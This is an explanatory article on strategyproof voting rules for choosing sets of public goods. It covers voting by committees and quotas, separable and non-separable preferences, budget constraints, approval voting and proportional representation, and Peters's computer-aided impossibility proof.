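Duggan and Schwartz suggest studying a weaker condition that allows manipulations that only shrink the set of winners. They note that their own proof relies on forbidding these manipulations. A similar impossibility does not hold in general under the weaker condition, because the five-student rule meets their other requirements and the only lies that help an optimist or a pessimist reduce two courses to one.

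More recent work on sets of winners also tends to allow that a voter can gain from a smaller set. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) studies rules that produce a shortlist, from which a later step picks one winner. A voter might value three candidates at 3, 2 and 1. If everyone on the shortlist has an equal chance of winning, a shortlist of her top two is worth 2.5 to her and her favourite alone is worth 3, so she gains when her second choice drops off the list.

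Karmokar and colleagues prove that when voters may also hold different beliefs about the final step, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimous agreement picks a voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and selects that voter's favourite.

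## What if voters care about every good on the menu?

Truthful voting is easier in one respect when every good affects every voter, as a council's bills do. If each voter likes or dislikes each bill regardless of which others pass, the council can vote on each one separately, and nobody can gain by lying, however many bills there are. But separate votes can produce a set of bills that every voter likes less than some other set.

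### A separate vote on each good

In symbols, a voter's preferences are separable if, for every set S and every good x outside it,

S ∪ {x} ≻ S exactly when {x} ≻ ∅.

So whether she likes a good never depends on what else passes, and her favourite set is exactly the goods she likes. For example, a voter has separable preferences if she gives each good a positive or negative value and ranks sets by their total value, as long as no two sets tie. With two goods, 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four possible sets are separable. A voter who likes both goods must put {A, B} first and ∅ last, so she can only choose the order of {A} and {B}.

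Under *voting by committees*, each voter submits a set of goods, and an honest voter submits her favourite set. Each good has a *committee*, which here means a list of *winning coalitions* of voters and is unrelated to electing a committee. A good passes exactly when the voters who included it in their sets form one of its winning coalitions. All the voters together must be a winning coalition, the empty group must not be one, and a winning coalition must stay winning when others join it.

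Different goods can have different committees. A council with a mayor and four other members might pass an ordinary bill with any three votes, but a tax bill only with the votes of the mayor and two others. The mayor can then veto a tax bill, so the rule isn't anonymous. An anonymous rule of this kind is called *voting by quota*. Each good x passes when at least q(x) voters support it, where the quota q(x) is a whole number from 1 to n. When n is odd and every quota is (n + 1)/2, this is good-by-good majority.

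### The theorem of 1991

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) shows that if voters may have any strict separable preferences and every set of goods can be chosen under some combination of ballots, then the strategyproof rules are exactly voting by committees. The anonymous rules among these are exactly voting by quota.

**Voting by committees is strategyproof.** Take a voter whose favourite set is T, and keep the other ballots fixed. Suppose that the group gets S when she submits T and S′ when she submits T′. The two ballots can differ in two ways:

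- T′ may leave out a good that she likes. The good then has one supporter fewer, so it may fail where it would have passed, but it can't pass where it would have failed.
- T′ may include a good that she dislikes. The good then has one supporter more, so it may pass where it would have failed, but not the reverse.

If T and T′ agree about a good, it has the same supporters under both, so the decision is the same. S′ can therefore differ from S only by lacking some goods she likes or containing some she dislikes. We can turn S into S′ by removing those liked goods and adding those disliked ones, one at a time. By separability, each step makes the set worse for her, so she likes S at least as much as S′.

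The group can also end up with any set, because if all voters submit the same set, every good in it has everyone's support and the other goods have none.

The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule works. It starts with a rule that is strategyproof and can produce every set, but might use the voters' full rankings. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou showed that the outcome of such a rule can depend only on each voter's favourite set, as Ju (2001) recounts in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings*. This is the difficult step, and the rest follows from a short argument.

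Suppose one voter changes her submitted set from T to T′ and the outcome changes from S to S′. Let x be a good that is in one outcome but not the other. If T is the voter's true favourite set, then S must include x if she likes it and leave it out if she doesn't. Otherwise, S′ would match her wishes on x and S would not. Because the rule doesn't depend on how strongly she feels about each good, we can suppose that x matters more to her than all the others together. She would then prefer S′ and could get it by submitting T′, which contradicts strategyproofness.

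By the same reasoning, S′ must include x exactly when T′ does, so T and T′ disagree about x. A voter can therefore change the decision on x only by changing her vote on x, and any change follows her new vote. So the decision on each good depends only on who supports it, and extra support can't hurt it, which is how a committee decides.

Anonymity requires coalitions of the same size to have the same power, which turns each committee into a quota. For a single good, the resulting rules are Moulin's quota majority methods, except the two that ignore the ballots.

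The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because separability rules out most rankings of the sets. In effect, a choice among 2ᵍ sets becomes g choices between two options, and there are many strategyproof rules for two options. As Arribillaga and Massó (2017) explain in *Comparing Voting by Committees According to Their Manipulability*, a voter deciding whether to support x needs to know only whether she likes x, not which other goods will pass.

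Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, prove more generally that a strategyproof rule must settle each component of a decision separately when voters have strict separable preferences and the set of possible preferences is rich enough. A component can have more than two options, such as different sizes for a park.

### Why students with unit demand are different

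This theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility for three or more courses, because unit demand isn't separable. A student who ranks the courses 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 prefers {2} to no courses, so separability would require her to prefer {1, 2} to {1}. But she doesn't benefit from adding course 2 when course 1 is already offered.

A voter with separable preferences also has no reason to abandon her favourite good for her second choice. She can honestly support both if she likes both, and if she likes only one, she doesn't want the other to pass. The student who ranked course 3 first but gained by voting for course 2 did not have separable preferences, because she wanted course 2 only if course 3 didn't run.

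Fish and colleagues' impossibility proof also relies on stability, which can force the department to run exactly one course. A council doesn't need to count a law's users, and in the setting of the 1991 theorem, it can pass any combination of bills.

### When one good changes the value of another

Suppose that A is a bridge and B is the road leading to it. One of three voters wants both built, but she would rather have neither than only one of them:

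{A, B} ≻ ∅ ≻ {A} ≻ {B}.

Her preferences aren't separable, because the bridge is worse than nothing by itself but makes things better once there is a road. The other two voters submit {A} and ∅, and the group decides on each good by majority vote. If she honestly submits {A, B}, the bridge has two supporters and the road has one, so the group builds only the bridge. If she submits ∅ instead, neither has a majority and the group builds nothing, which she prefers.

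Goods can also be substitutes. Arribillaga and Massó describe a department that is hiring. A voter likes candidates x, y and z, but x and y work in the same field and she cares about diversity, so she prefers {x, z} to {x, y, z}. Her view of y depends on whether the department hires x.

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou showed that voting by committees cannot accommodate the voter who wants both the bridge and the road, as long as no voter has a veto. Hatsumi, Berga and Serizawa (2014), in *A maximal domain for strategy-proof and no-vetoer rules*, extended this to all rules. If voters may have any separable preferences and at least one kind of non-separable preference, every strategyproof rule for three or more voters has a vetoer, a voter who can submit a ballot that rules out some set whatever the others do.

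Hatsumi and colleagues give a short proof for two goods and three voters. Suppose there were such a rule. When all three voters have separable preferences, the 1991 theorem applies, so the rule uses committees. Without vetoers, one voter can't pass a good but any two can, so the rule is majority voting on each good. Now suppose voter 1 has the same preferences as the voter above, while voter 3 has separable preferences and wants neither good.

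1. Suppose voter 2 has separable preferences and wants both goods. If voter 1 pretended to have separable preferences with {A, B} on top, both goods would have two supporters and she would get her favourite set. So the rule must also choose {A, B} when she is honest.
2. Now suppose instead that voter 2's ranking is {A} ≻ {A, B} ≻ ∅ ≻ {B}. The rule can't choose {A}, because voter 1 prefers ∅ and could get it by pretending to want nothing. It can't choose {A, B} either. A voter 1 with separable preferences who wanted both goods would get only {A} by being honest, so she would gain by pretending to have the non-separable ranking. The rule must therefore choose ∅ or {B}.
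3. Voter 2 likes both of these less than {A, B}. By step 1, she can get {A, B} by pretending that it is her favourite set, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

Changing the rule to protect voter 1 therefore gives another voter a reason to lie. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) finds that separability is also the limit for a class of rules that must withstand fake voters.

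Vetoes leave a little more room. In an example from Hatsumi and colleagues, three voters pass A only if they all support it, but B needs only one supporter. Truthfulness then survives if some voters have the non-separable ranking

∅ ≻ {B} ≻ {A, B} ≻ {A}.

Such a voter honestly submits ∅, which blocks A. If B passes anyway, the only other set she could bring about is {A, B}, which she likes less. Under good-by-good majority, the same voter could have a reason to lie. If the others submitted {A, B} and {A}, her honest ballot would give {A}, her worst result, and adding B to her ballot would change it to {A, B}.

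These theorems concern whether the set of all separable preferences can be enlarged, so they don't rule out truthful rules for a different set that leaves out some separable preferences. Hatsumi and colleagues leave open whether the separable domain is the only largest possible domain that contains a certain minimal variety of preferences. Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, study decisions with several components and weaken separability to a condition they call semi-separability. With a suitable variety of preferences, truthful rules still have to settle each component separately.

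Indifference is easier to accommodate. Ju allows each good to be a *null* for some voters, meaning that it makes no difference to them, whatever else passes. Voting by committees remains strategyproof, but other strategyproof rules become possible, such as passing a bill when more voters like it than dislike it. If four of eleven voters like a bill, three dislike it and four don't care, this rule passes it, whereas a quota of six would reject it. A voter who likes the bill can only hurt its chances by claiming to dislike it or not to care. Under unit demand, a course isn't a null, because it may be worthless next to a better course but valuable on its own.

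### How much a voter needs to know to lie safely

The voter who wanted both the bridge and the road gained by submitting ∅. But if the others had submitted {A} and {A, B}, the same lie would have left her with only the bridge, while her honest ballot would have given her both goods. She needs to know both of the other ballots to be sure that lying won't leave her worse off.

Yoshimura measures how well a rule resists such lies when preferences may be non-separable. A lie is *safe* if, given the ballots a voter knows, it might help her and can't hurt her. Yoshimura's measure is the smallest number of other ballots whose contents could make a safe lie possible for some voter. For voting by quota, it is the smallest value of

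min(q(x), n − q(x) + 1)

over all goods x. The two numbers are how many supporters guarantee that x passes and how many voters must leave it out to guarantee that it fails. With 101 voters, good-by-good majority gives 51. A quota of 67 for every good gives 35, and a quota of 1 or 101 for even one good brings the number down to 1. For odd n, good-by-good majority is the only quota rule that reaches the maximum of (n + 1)/2.

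Arribillaga and Massó rank the rules differently, by which preferences could ever give a voter a reason to lie. By this criterion, all rules whose quotas are strictly between 1 and n are equally manipulable, and no quota rule is worse. Quotas of 1 and n do best because they limit what a lie can achieve, as in the example with a veto. Good-by-good majority therefore gives more kinds of voters an occasional reason to lie, but a voter who wants no risk of the lie backfiring needs to know more about the other ballots. Which criterion matters more depends on how much voters know about each other. In a committee of five colleagues who talk over lunch, having to know three of the other four ballots may do little to prevent lying.

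### Sets that everyone would reject

Even with separable preferences and honest ballots, separate votes can lead to a bad result. Suppose each of three voters values her own good at +3 and the other two at −1:

| Set | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| {A, B} | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| {A, B, C} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each good has only one supporter, so majority rule chooses nothing. But all three voters would rather have all three goods, so the result is not *Pareto efficient*. For strict preferences, this means that everyone prefers some other set.

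The ballots show that voter 1 dislikes B and C, but not that her dislike is mild. The group could instead ask voters for their values and choose every good with a positive total. If everyone reports honestly, each total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and all three goods are chosen. But voter 1 can report −3 for both B and C, which lowers each of their totals to −1. She then gets A alone, which is worth 3 to her, instead of all three goods, which are worth 1.

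Changing the quotas doesn't solve the problem either. Shimomura (1996), in *Partially efficient voting by committees*, identifies three ways in which a committee rule can go wrong with as few as two goods. In each case, the voters form two groups whose members think alike:

| What the groups can do | Group 1's ranking | Group 2's ranking | Result | Everyone prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 can pass A but not B | {A, B} ≻ {B} ≻ {A} ≻ ∅ | ∅ ≻ {B} ≻ {A} ≻ {A, B} | {A} | {B} |
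| Group 1 can pass A, and group 2 can pass B | {A} ≻ ∅ ≻ {A, B} ≻ {B} | {B} ≻ ∅ ≻ {A, B} ≻ {A} | {A, B} | ∅ |
| Group 1 can't pass A, and group 2 can't pass B | {A} ≻ {A, B} ≻ ∅ ≻ {B} | {B} ≻ {A, B} ≻ ∅ ≻ {A} | ∅ | {A, B} |

To avoid the first problem, a rule must use the same committee for every good. To avoid the other two, exactly one group must be a winning coalition whenever the voters split into two groups. Shimomura calls a rule with these properties *voting by stable committee* ("stable" here is unrelated to stable menus).

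Among quota rules, only good-by-good majority with an odd number of voters qualifies. An even number of voters can split into equal halves, and then either both halves reach the quota or neither does. With an odd number, a quota below (n + 1)/2 allows both sides of a close split to win, and a quota above that allows both to lose.

Shimomura notes that with two goods, every stable committee gives an efficient result, so good-by-good majority with an odd number of voters is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient. With three or more goods, good-by-good majority isn't efficient, as the first example shows for three voters. A larger odd group can split into three blocs, none of them a majority, with the same preferences as the three voters. If there are more than three goods, we can assume everybody dislikes the extra ones. So no quota rule is efficient for three or more goods. Barberà, Sonnenschein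 and Zhou proved the more general result that only a dictatorship is both strategyproof and efficient in this case.

If voters may be indifferent to some goods, even a dictatorship can be inefficient. Suppose the dictator doesn't care about a bill that everyone else wants. A committee rule that follows only her wishes doesn't pass the bill, although passing it would help the others without hurting her. Ju shows that an efficient rule of the kind he studies has to consult the voters in a fixed order, with each one choosing among the sets that those before her like equally well.

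Shimomura asks how similar voters' preferences must be for a rule to guarantee an efficient result. His condition of *partial efficiency* requires an efficient result whenever some set is first or second on every voter's ranking. The strategyproof rules that meet this condition are exactly voting by stable committee. These rules also guarantee an efficient result when some set is in every voter's top three. But if there are at least three goods, dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that guarantee an efficient result whenever some set is in every voter's top four.

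The example with three voters is just beyond this limit. Voter 1 likes {A} best, followed by {A, B} and {A, C} in either order, and then {A, B, C}. The full set is therefore fourth on her ranking and, by symmetry, on the others' rankings too.

The requirement of partial efficiency already excludes most truthful rules. For three goods, the numbers are:

| Voters | Voting by committees | Voting by quota | Voting by stable committee | Dictatorships |
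|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4,574,296 | 64 | 12 | 4 |

With three voters, the only stable committee that isn't a dictatorship is good-by-good majority. With two or four, none is anonymous.

### When most voters prefer the opposite

A result can be efficient even if most voters dislike it. Suppose five voters submit {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C}. Each good has three supporters, so majority rule chooses all three. If every voter gives equal weight to each good, the first three voters, a majority, would rather have nothing, because each gets one good they like and two they dislike. The result is still efficient because it is the other two voters' favourite set.

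This is an example of *Anscombe's paradox*, which *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) defines as a case where more than half of the voters disagree with the majority decision on more than half of the topics. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes it as a vote between two proposals, where the set chosen by separate majority votes on each good loses to its opposite. In the example, {A, B, C} loses to the empty set by three votes to two.

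The paradox can't occur if the majorities are large enough. Suppose that, averaged over the goods, at least three quarters of the voters agree with the decision. Then at most a quarter of all votes are losing votes. If more than half of the voters each disagreed with more than half of the decisions, their losing votes alone would make up more than a quarter of all votes, which is impossible. In the example, only 9 of the 15 votes agree with the decisions.

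It also can't occur if the voters are alike enough that every pair disagrees on less than about 41.4 per cent of the issues, according to a result by Laffond and Lainé cited in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023). The voters who submitted {A} and {B} disagree on two issues out of three, which is above that limit.

This example depends on voters weighting the goods equally. If the first voter valued A at +3 and the other goods at −1 each, she would prefer all three goods to nothing, and only two of the five voters would object. Her ballot would still be {A}, so we can't tell from the ballots alone whether most voters are unhappy with the result.

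A group that does give equal weight to each good might try to correct the result. *The Price of Majority Support* suggests looking at the sets that have majority support and choosing the one closest to the good-by-good majority outcome. In the example, the group would drop one good. It could choose any of the three pairs, since four of the five voters agree with each pair on at least two of the three goods.

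But this correction gives a voter a reason to lie. Suppose the group drops C. The voter who wants only C then gets the two goods she dislikes and not the one she likes. If she submits {A, C} instead, A has four supporters, and B and C have three each. Only two voters appear to disagree with {A, B, C} on most goods, so the group makes no correction and chooses all three, which gives her C as well as A and B. If the group drops A or B instead, the voter who wants only that good can gain from a similar lie. The 1991 theorem implies that some such lie must exist, because the corrected rule can produce every set but lets the votes on A and B affect the decision on C.

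## What if some sets of goods cannot be chosen?

Voting on each good separately works only if the group can carry out whatever combination wins. A budget may not cover all the winners, a council may have exactly three plots to fill, or two projects may need the same site. If the group can't carry out the winning combination, it has to change the result. Votes on one good then affect the decision on another, which can give voters a reason to lie.

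### Dropping the least popular winner

Suppose five voters consider projects A, B and C, and the budget covers any two of them. A project passes if at least three voters support it. If all three pass, the council drops the one with the fewest votes, or the last of these in the alphabet if there is a tie. The honest ballots are:

- Voter 1: B and C
- Voters 2 and 3: A and B
- Voters 4 and 5: A and C

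Project A has four votes, and B and C have three each. All three pass, but the council can't afford them all, so it drops C and builds A and B. Suppose voter 1 likes C more than B. If she lies and votes only for C, B fails with two votes and the council builds A and C. A different tie-break wouldn't solve the problem. If the council dropped B instead, a voter with the same ballot who liked B more than C could gain by leaving out C.

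The council could try to avoid correction by setting quotas so high that the winners always fit together. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, show that a voter can still gain by misreporting her favourite allowed set. In their example, three voters can have x or y or neither, but not both. Each voter submits her favourite allowed set, and a good needs all three votes. Voters 2 and 3 submit {y}. Voter 1 would most like both goods, but that isn't allowed, so she submits her next choice, {x}. Neither good passes. If she submits {y} instead, y passes, and she prefers that to nothing.

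Lowering the quota to two still keeps x and y from both passing, but it doesn't remove the problem. If voter 3 submits the empty set, x and y have one vote each, and voter 1 can again get y by voting for it.

### Splitting the decision into independent parts

Barberà and colleagues identified every strategyproof rule for any family of allowed sets. They considered separable preferences and the special case of *additive* preferences, where a voter ranks sets by the total value of their goods.

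Suppose a council has these options:

- It must build either a bridge or a tunnel, but not both.
- It may build a road, and it may add street lights only if it builds the road.
- It may build a playground.

Of the 32 sets of these five goods, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 are allowed. The theorem describes in three steps the truthful rules that can produce each of the 12.

**Every truthful rule still uses committees.** Each voter now submits her favourite allowed set, and the winning coalitions for different goods must together guarantee that the result is an allowed set.

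**The allowed sets determine how finely the decision can be split into independent parts.** A group of goods forms an independent part if the choice within the group never limits the choice outside it. The playground is a part by itself. The bridge and the tunnel form one part because the council must build exactly one of them, and the road and the lights form another because the lights need the road. Barberà and colleagues prove that every family of allowed sets has exactly one finest split into independent parts.

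**The number of choices in each part determines the rule.** With additive preferences, the truthful rules are:

| Part | Choices | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| playground | build it or not | any committee, for example a majority |
| bridge and tunnel | bridge, or tunnel | any committee choosing between the two |
| road and lights | nothing, road, or road with lights | one voter |

If the bridge has a quota of q among n voters, the tunnel wins whenever the bridge gets fewer than q votes, so the tunnel's quota is n + 1 − q. A vote can therefore settle any part with two choices, but a part with three or more needs a dictator. Different parts may have different dictators.

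The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that only a dictatorship is truthful here, because voters with additive preferences can rank the three choices for the road in any order. For example, a voter who values the road at −1 and the lights at +2 ranks the road with lights first, nothing second and the road alone last. In the general proof, Barberà and colleagues show that a part with at least three choices always includes three that voters can rank in any order above the rest.

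Conversely, these rules are truthful because a voter's total benefit is the sum of her benefits from each part. Her vote on one part does not affect the others, and she cannot improve her result on any part by lying.

### When the parts affect each other's value

With separable preferences, that last argument can fail. Consider only the bridge, the tunnel and the playground, and a voter with this ranking:

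{tunnel, playground} ≻ {bridge, playground} ≻ {bridge} ≻ {tunnel}.

She likes each of the three goods whatever else the council builds, so her preferences can be separable. But she prefers the tunnel if there is a playground and the bridge if there isn't. No additive preference allows this, because the value of the playground would cancel out of the comparison.

Suppose there are three voters and a majority decides each part. Voter 1 has the ranking above, voter 2 wants the bridge, and voter 3 wants the tunnel. Voters 2 and 3 both oppose the playground. If voter 1 votes honestly for the tunnel and the playground, she gets the tunnel alone, her worst result. If she votes for the bridge instead, she gets the bridge alone, which she prefers.

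Barberà and colleagues prove that when voters may have any separable preferences and a truthful rule can produce at least three sets, either one voter decides everything, or each good is always chosen, never chosen, or decided by a vote that doesn't affect the other goods. For the council's 12 sets, only a dictatorship is possible. Without constraints, additive and separable preferences led to the same rules.

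Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help much. *Committee formation under constraints through randomized voting rules on separable domains* (Roy and Sadhukhan, 2023) shows this for any constraint that does more than require or exclude particular goods. Under such a constraint, a random rule that can produce every allowed set is truthful exactly when it draws a single voter with fixed probabilities and follows that voter's wishes.

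### Budgets and fixed numbers of goods

A budget that covers any two of three projects, A, B and C, allows seven sets. The choice can't be split into independent decisions, because building A rules out building both B and C. Even with additive preferences, the only truthful rule that can produce all seven sets is a dictatorship.

The same is true if the group must choose exactly k of g goods, where g is at least 3 and k is between 1 and g − 1. Any smaller group of goods can fill different numbers of the k places, which changes how many are left for the rest. The decision is therefore a single part with at least three choices, and a truthful rule must give it a dictator. For k = 1, this is ordinary voting for a single winner, and Barberà and colleagues obtain the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a special case. For k = 2 and g = 3, choosing two goods means choosing one to leave out. Reffgen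 (2011), in *Essays on Strategy-proof Social Choice*, also proves a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for sets of a fixed size.

A group can avoid a dictator by giving up some of the allowed sets. With a budget for two projects, the council could always build A and hold a majority vote between B and C. Only {A, B} and {A, C} are then possible, so nobody gains by lying. But the council could never build B and C together, even if everyone preferred that.

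*Strategy-proof Choice under Monotonic Additive Preferences* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020) studies the case where every voter gives every good a positive value, which seems plausible for a list of local improvements. The theorem for additive preferences still holds, with the extra condition that no set the rule can produce may contain another, even though ruling out negative values could have allowed more truthful rules.

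To see why, suppose that a truthful rule could produce both S and a larger set S′ that contains it, but nothing larger than S′. Starting from ballots that lead to S, the voters switch one at a time to a ranking that puts S′ first among the possible sets and values each good in S more than all the goods outside S together. A switch can't remove a good in S, because a voter with the new ranking would then gain by reporting her old one. It also can't keep all of S and add something, because a voter with the old ranking would then gain by reporting the new one. The result is therefore still S after everyone has switched. This is a contradiction, because a truthful rule that can produce S′ must choose it when everyone ranks it first.

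If everyone likes every project, a truthful council can't build A and B on some occasions and A alone on others. It can vote between two of the three affordable pairs, but it needs a dictator to choose among all three.

### Goods that come in several levels

Some public goods come in several versions. A park might be small, medium or large, and it might close at dusk or at midnight. Barberà and colleagues point out that we can describe any option by the characteristics it has or lacks. If we treat each size as a separate good and require that exactly one be chosen, their theorem also covers the park.

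Suppose each voter values a park by adding a value for its size to a value for its closing time. If the council can combine any of the three sizes with either closing time, the decision has two separate parts. A dictator has to choose the size, but voters can choose the closing time by majority. If the council can't afford to keep a large park open until midnight, the available sizes depend on the closing time. The two parts then become a single decision with five options, and a dictator has to make it.

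In *Strategy-proof voting for multiple public goods*, Reffgen and Svensson (2012) study options that specify one level from each of several finite categories, where some combinations may be unavailable. They characterise all the strategyproof rules for additive preferences and for two kinds of separable preferences, which they call completely and weakly separable. This generalises the 2005 results from yes-or-no goods to goods with any finite number of levels. In the earlier *Strategy-proof allocation of multiple public goods*, Svensson and Torstensson let voters rank the goods within each category in any order and required separability only between categories. They also found a unique split into parts, with a dictator for each part.

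### Choosing the k most approved goods

The dictatorship result for "exactly k goods" assumes that voters may value some goods much more than others. Suppose instead that each voter approves some goods and cares only about how many of them win. *Approval voting* chooses the k goods with the most approvals, breaking ties by a fixed order. It is strategyproof and treats all voters alike.

To prove this, let T be the set of goods a voter truly approves. Suppose the group chooses W when she submits T, and W′ when she submits some other ballot. If W′ contained more of her approved goods than W, two things would follow, because both sets have k members:

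- some good x that she approves is in W′ but not in W;
- some good y that she doesn't approve is in W but not in W′.

When she is honest, y finishes ahead of x, either on approvals or on the tie-break. Her lie can't give x more approvals, because she already approves x, and it can't give y fewer, because she doesn't approve y. So y still finishes ahead of x. W′ therefore can't include x and leave out y, so the lie can't have helped her.

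The proof also covers a voter who actively dislikes the goods she doesn't approve. Peters (2021) observes in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* that she would rank sets of a fixed size the same way, since each extra approved good replaces an unapproved one. The proof doesn't cover a voter who likes some approved goods more than others. Voter 1 in the budget example approved both B and C but preferred C, and could gain from the same lie under approval voting with k = 2.

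### Why minorities lose out

Approval voting can leave large minorities with nothing. In an example from Peters, nine voters fill three places. Five approve a, b and c, and the other four approve only d. Approval voting chooses a, b and c, although the four supporters of d make up more than a third of the voters.

*Proportional Approval Voting*, or PAV, corrects this. For each voter, a set gets 1 point for the first good in it that the voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. PAV picks the set with the highest total. In the example, {a, b, c} scores 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 9.2, while {a, b, d} scores 5 × (1 + 1/2) + 4 = 11.5, so the minority gets d.

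But PAV gives voters a reason to hide their support for popular goods. Suppose three goods are to be chosen, three voters approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. PAV chooses {a, b, c}. If one of the two supporters of d approves only d, PAV chooses {a, b, d}, and she gets all three goods she likes instead of two. This is called *free riding*, because she relies on others to get a and b chosen.

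Peters proved that no change to the scoring can fix this. His theorem concerns rules that always choose exactly one set of k candidates, and it uses three weak conditions:

- **Proportionality.** Suppose that any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. If at least n/k voters approve only candidate c, then c must win.
- **Strategyproofness.** No voter can drop candidates from her honest ballot and thereby keep all the approved winners she would have had and gain at least one more.
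- **Weak efficiency.** If voters approve at least k candidates between them, no candidate without any approvals wins.

No rule meets all three conditions if k is at least 3, the number of voters n is a multiple of k, and there are at least k + 1 candidates. In 2020, Peters added weak efficiency to close a gap in the version he published in 2018.

### A proof found by computer

Peters found the proof with a SAT solver, a program similar to z3 that works only with true-or-false conditions. With three voters, four candidates and three places, each voter has 14 possible ballots, so there are 2,744 combinations of ballots and four possible results for each. He introduced a true-or-false variable for each pairing of a combination with a result, and wrote the axioms as conditions on these variables. The solver found that the conditions can't all hold. Another program then extracted a small set of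 contradictory conditions, from which Peters wrote a proof that people can check by hand.

With three voters and three places, one voter is enough to elect a candidate under the proportionality condition. If one voter approves only d and nobody else approves d, a truthful rule must elect d even when the other two ballots overlap. Otherwise it would elect a, b and c. If the other two voters truly approved all three of those candidates, proportionality would require d to win, but they could drop candidates from their ballots, one voter at a time, until they reached the ballots that elect a, b and c. The voter whose change produced that result would gain by misreporting.

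The proof goes through these ballots:

| Row | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | c | d | a, c, d |
| 2 | b | a, c | d | b, c, d |
| 3 | b | a | c, d | a, b, d |
| 4 | b | a, d | c | a, b, c |
| 5 | b | d | a, c | b, c, d |
| 6 | b | c, d | a | a, b, d |
| 7 | b | c | a, d | a, b, c |

In row 1, c and d must win, and we can label the other two candidates so that a is the third winner. Now let voter 2 approve a as well as c. She could get both by approving only c, as in row 1, so the rule must also give her both when she is honest. The winners are still a, c and d.

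Next, voter 1 drops a, which gives row 2. Both b and d must win. If a were the third winner, voter 1 would have gained b by dropping a, so the third winner must be c. Each later row follows in the same way, with one voter adding a candidate and another dropping one.

If voter 1 approves a again after row 7, the winners must still be a, b and c, because she could get both a and b by dropping a. But voter 3, who approves a and d, can now drop a, which restores the approvals in row 1, where both a and d win. She gains by lying, so no rule can meet the conditions.

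Peters extends this to larger elections by hand. The proof enlarges the electorate by copying each voter the same number of times, which is why the theorem requires n to be a multiple of k.

### Where the conflict stops

For a single winner, approval voting is proportional and strategyproof. With two winners and an odd number of voters, it also meets a stronger condition called *justified representation*. With n voters and k winners, this requires that if at least n/k voters all approve some candidate, at least one of them approves a winner. When k is two and n is odd, such a group is a majority, so the most approved candidate must also have majority support. Any two majorities share a voter, so someone in the group approves that candidate, who is a winner.

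With two winners, an even number of voters and at least four candidates, the conditions conflict again if they are made slightly stronger. The stronger conditions require the rule to resist every false ballot, not just those that drop candidates, and to represent any half of the voters who submit identical ballots, even if those voters approve several candidates.

For three or more winners, the SAT solver found truthful proportional rules in some small elections where n isn't a multiple of k. Peters doesn't know whether such rules exist for large n. But no such rule exists for n ≥ k² if any group of more than n/(k + 1) voters who all approve the same single candidate must be able to elect that candidate.

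The conflict also doesn't arise when voters have unit demand. The *Chamberlin–Courant rule* picks the set of k goods that gives the most voters at least one good they approve, and Peters notes that it satisfies justified representation. A short argument, not in his paper, shows that it is also strategyproof for these voters if ties are broken in a fixed order.

A voter who already gets a good she approves of has nothing to gain by lying. Suppose instead that an honest voter gets none from the chosen set W but would get one from W′. Since the rule chose W on her honest ballot, W must satisfy at least as many voters as W′, and win the tie-break if the numbers are equal. A false ballot can't raise the score of W′, which already has her one point, or lower the score of W, which has none from her. So W still beats W′.

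Free riding under PAV works because a voter wants several winners. A student who can take only one elective has no use for extra ones, so she lacks this reason to free ride. This argument assumes she is indifferent among the courses she approves, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility results for full rankings.

### Proportionality and the cost of lying

*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) settled how much proportionality a rule can achieve when voters are honest. It proves that there is always a committee in the *core*. A committee is in the core if no group of voters all strictly prefer another committee that is no larger than their share of the electorate entitles them to. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for finding a committee in the core.

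But a rule that always chooses from the core meets Peters's proportionality condition. If n/k voters approved only c and c lost, they would all prefer the one-member committee {c}, so the chosen committee would not be in the core. So such a rule can't be strategyproof if it also meets the other conditions of his theorem.

In *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Sinay and Gonen (2026) ask instead how much a voter must know before she can free ride safely, where "safely" has the same meaning as in Yoshimura's measure for voting by quota. Under PAV, knowing ⌈n/k⌉ other ballots can be enough, because that many supporters can guarantee a candidate's win without her vote. If she knows at most ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ − 1 other ballots, she can never safely leave a candidate she approves of off her ballot.

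The number she needs to know is therefore smaller for larger committees. To raise it, Sinay and Gonen make the points fall more slowly. In their family of rules, a voter's jth approved winner is worth d/(j + d − 1) points. This is PAV when d = 1, and it approaches approval voting as d grows. A group with a common candidate must then be d times as large to be sure of representation. With 100 voters and ten places, their guarantees are:

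| d | Points for a second approved winner | Group size that guarantees representation | Other ballots a voter can know without having a safe lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PAV) | 1/2 | 10 | up to 8 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 20 | up to 14 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 30 | up to 19 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 50 | up to 25 |

Moving from d = 1 to d = 2 removes the guarantee for minorities of between 10 and 19 voters, but adds protection against voters who know up to six more ballots. This protection works only against voters who take no risks and who lie by dropping candidates. A voter who has seen a reliable opinion poll may be willing to drop a popular candidate without knowing for certain how anyone else will vote.

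## Do goods placed along a line allow truthful choice?

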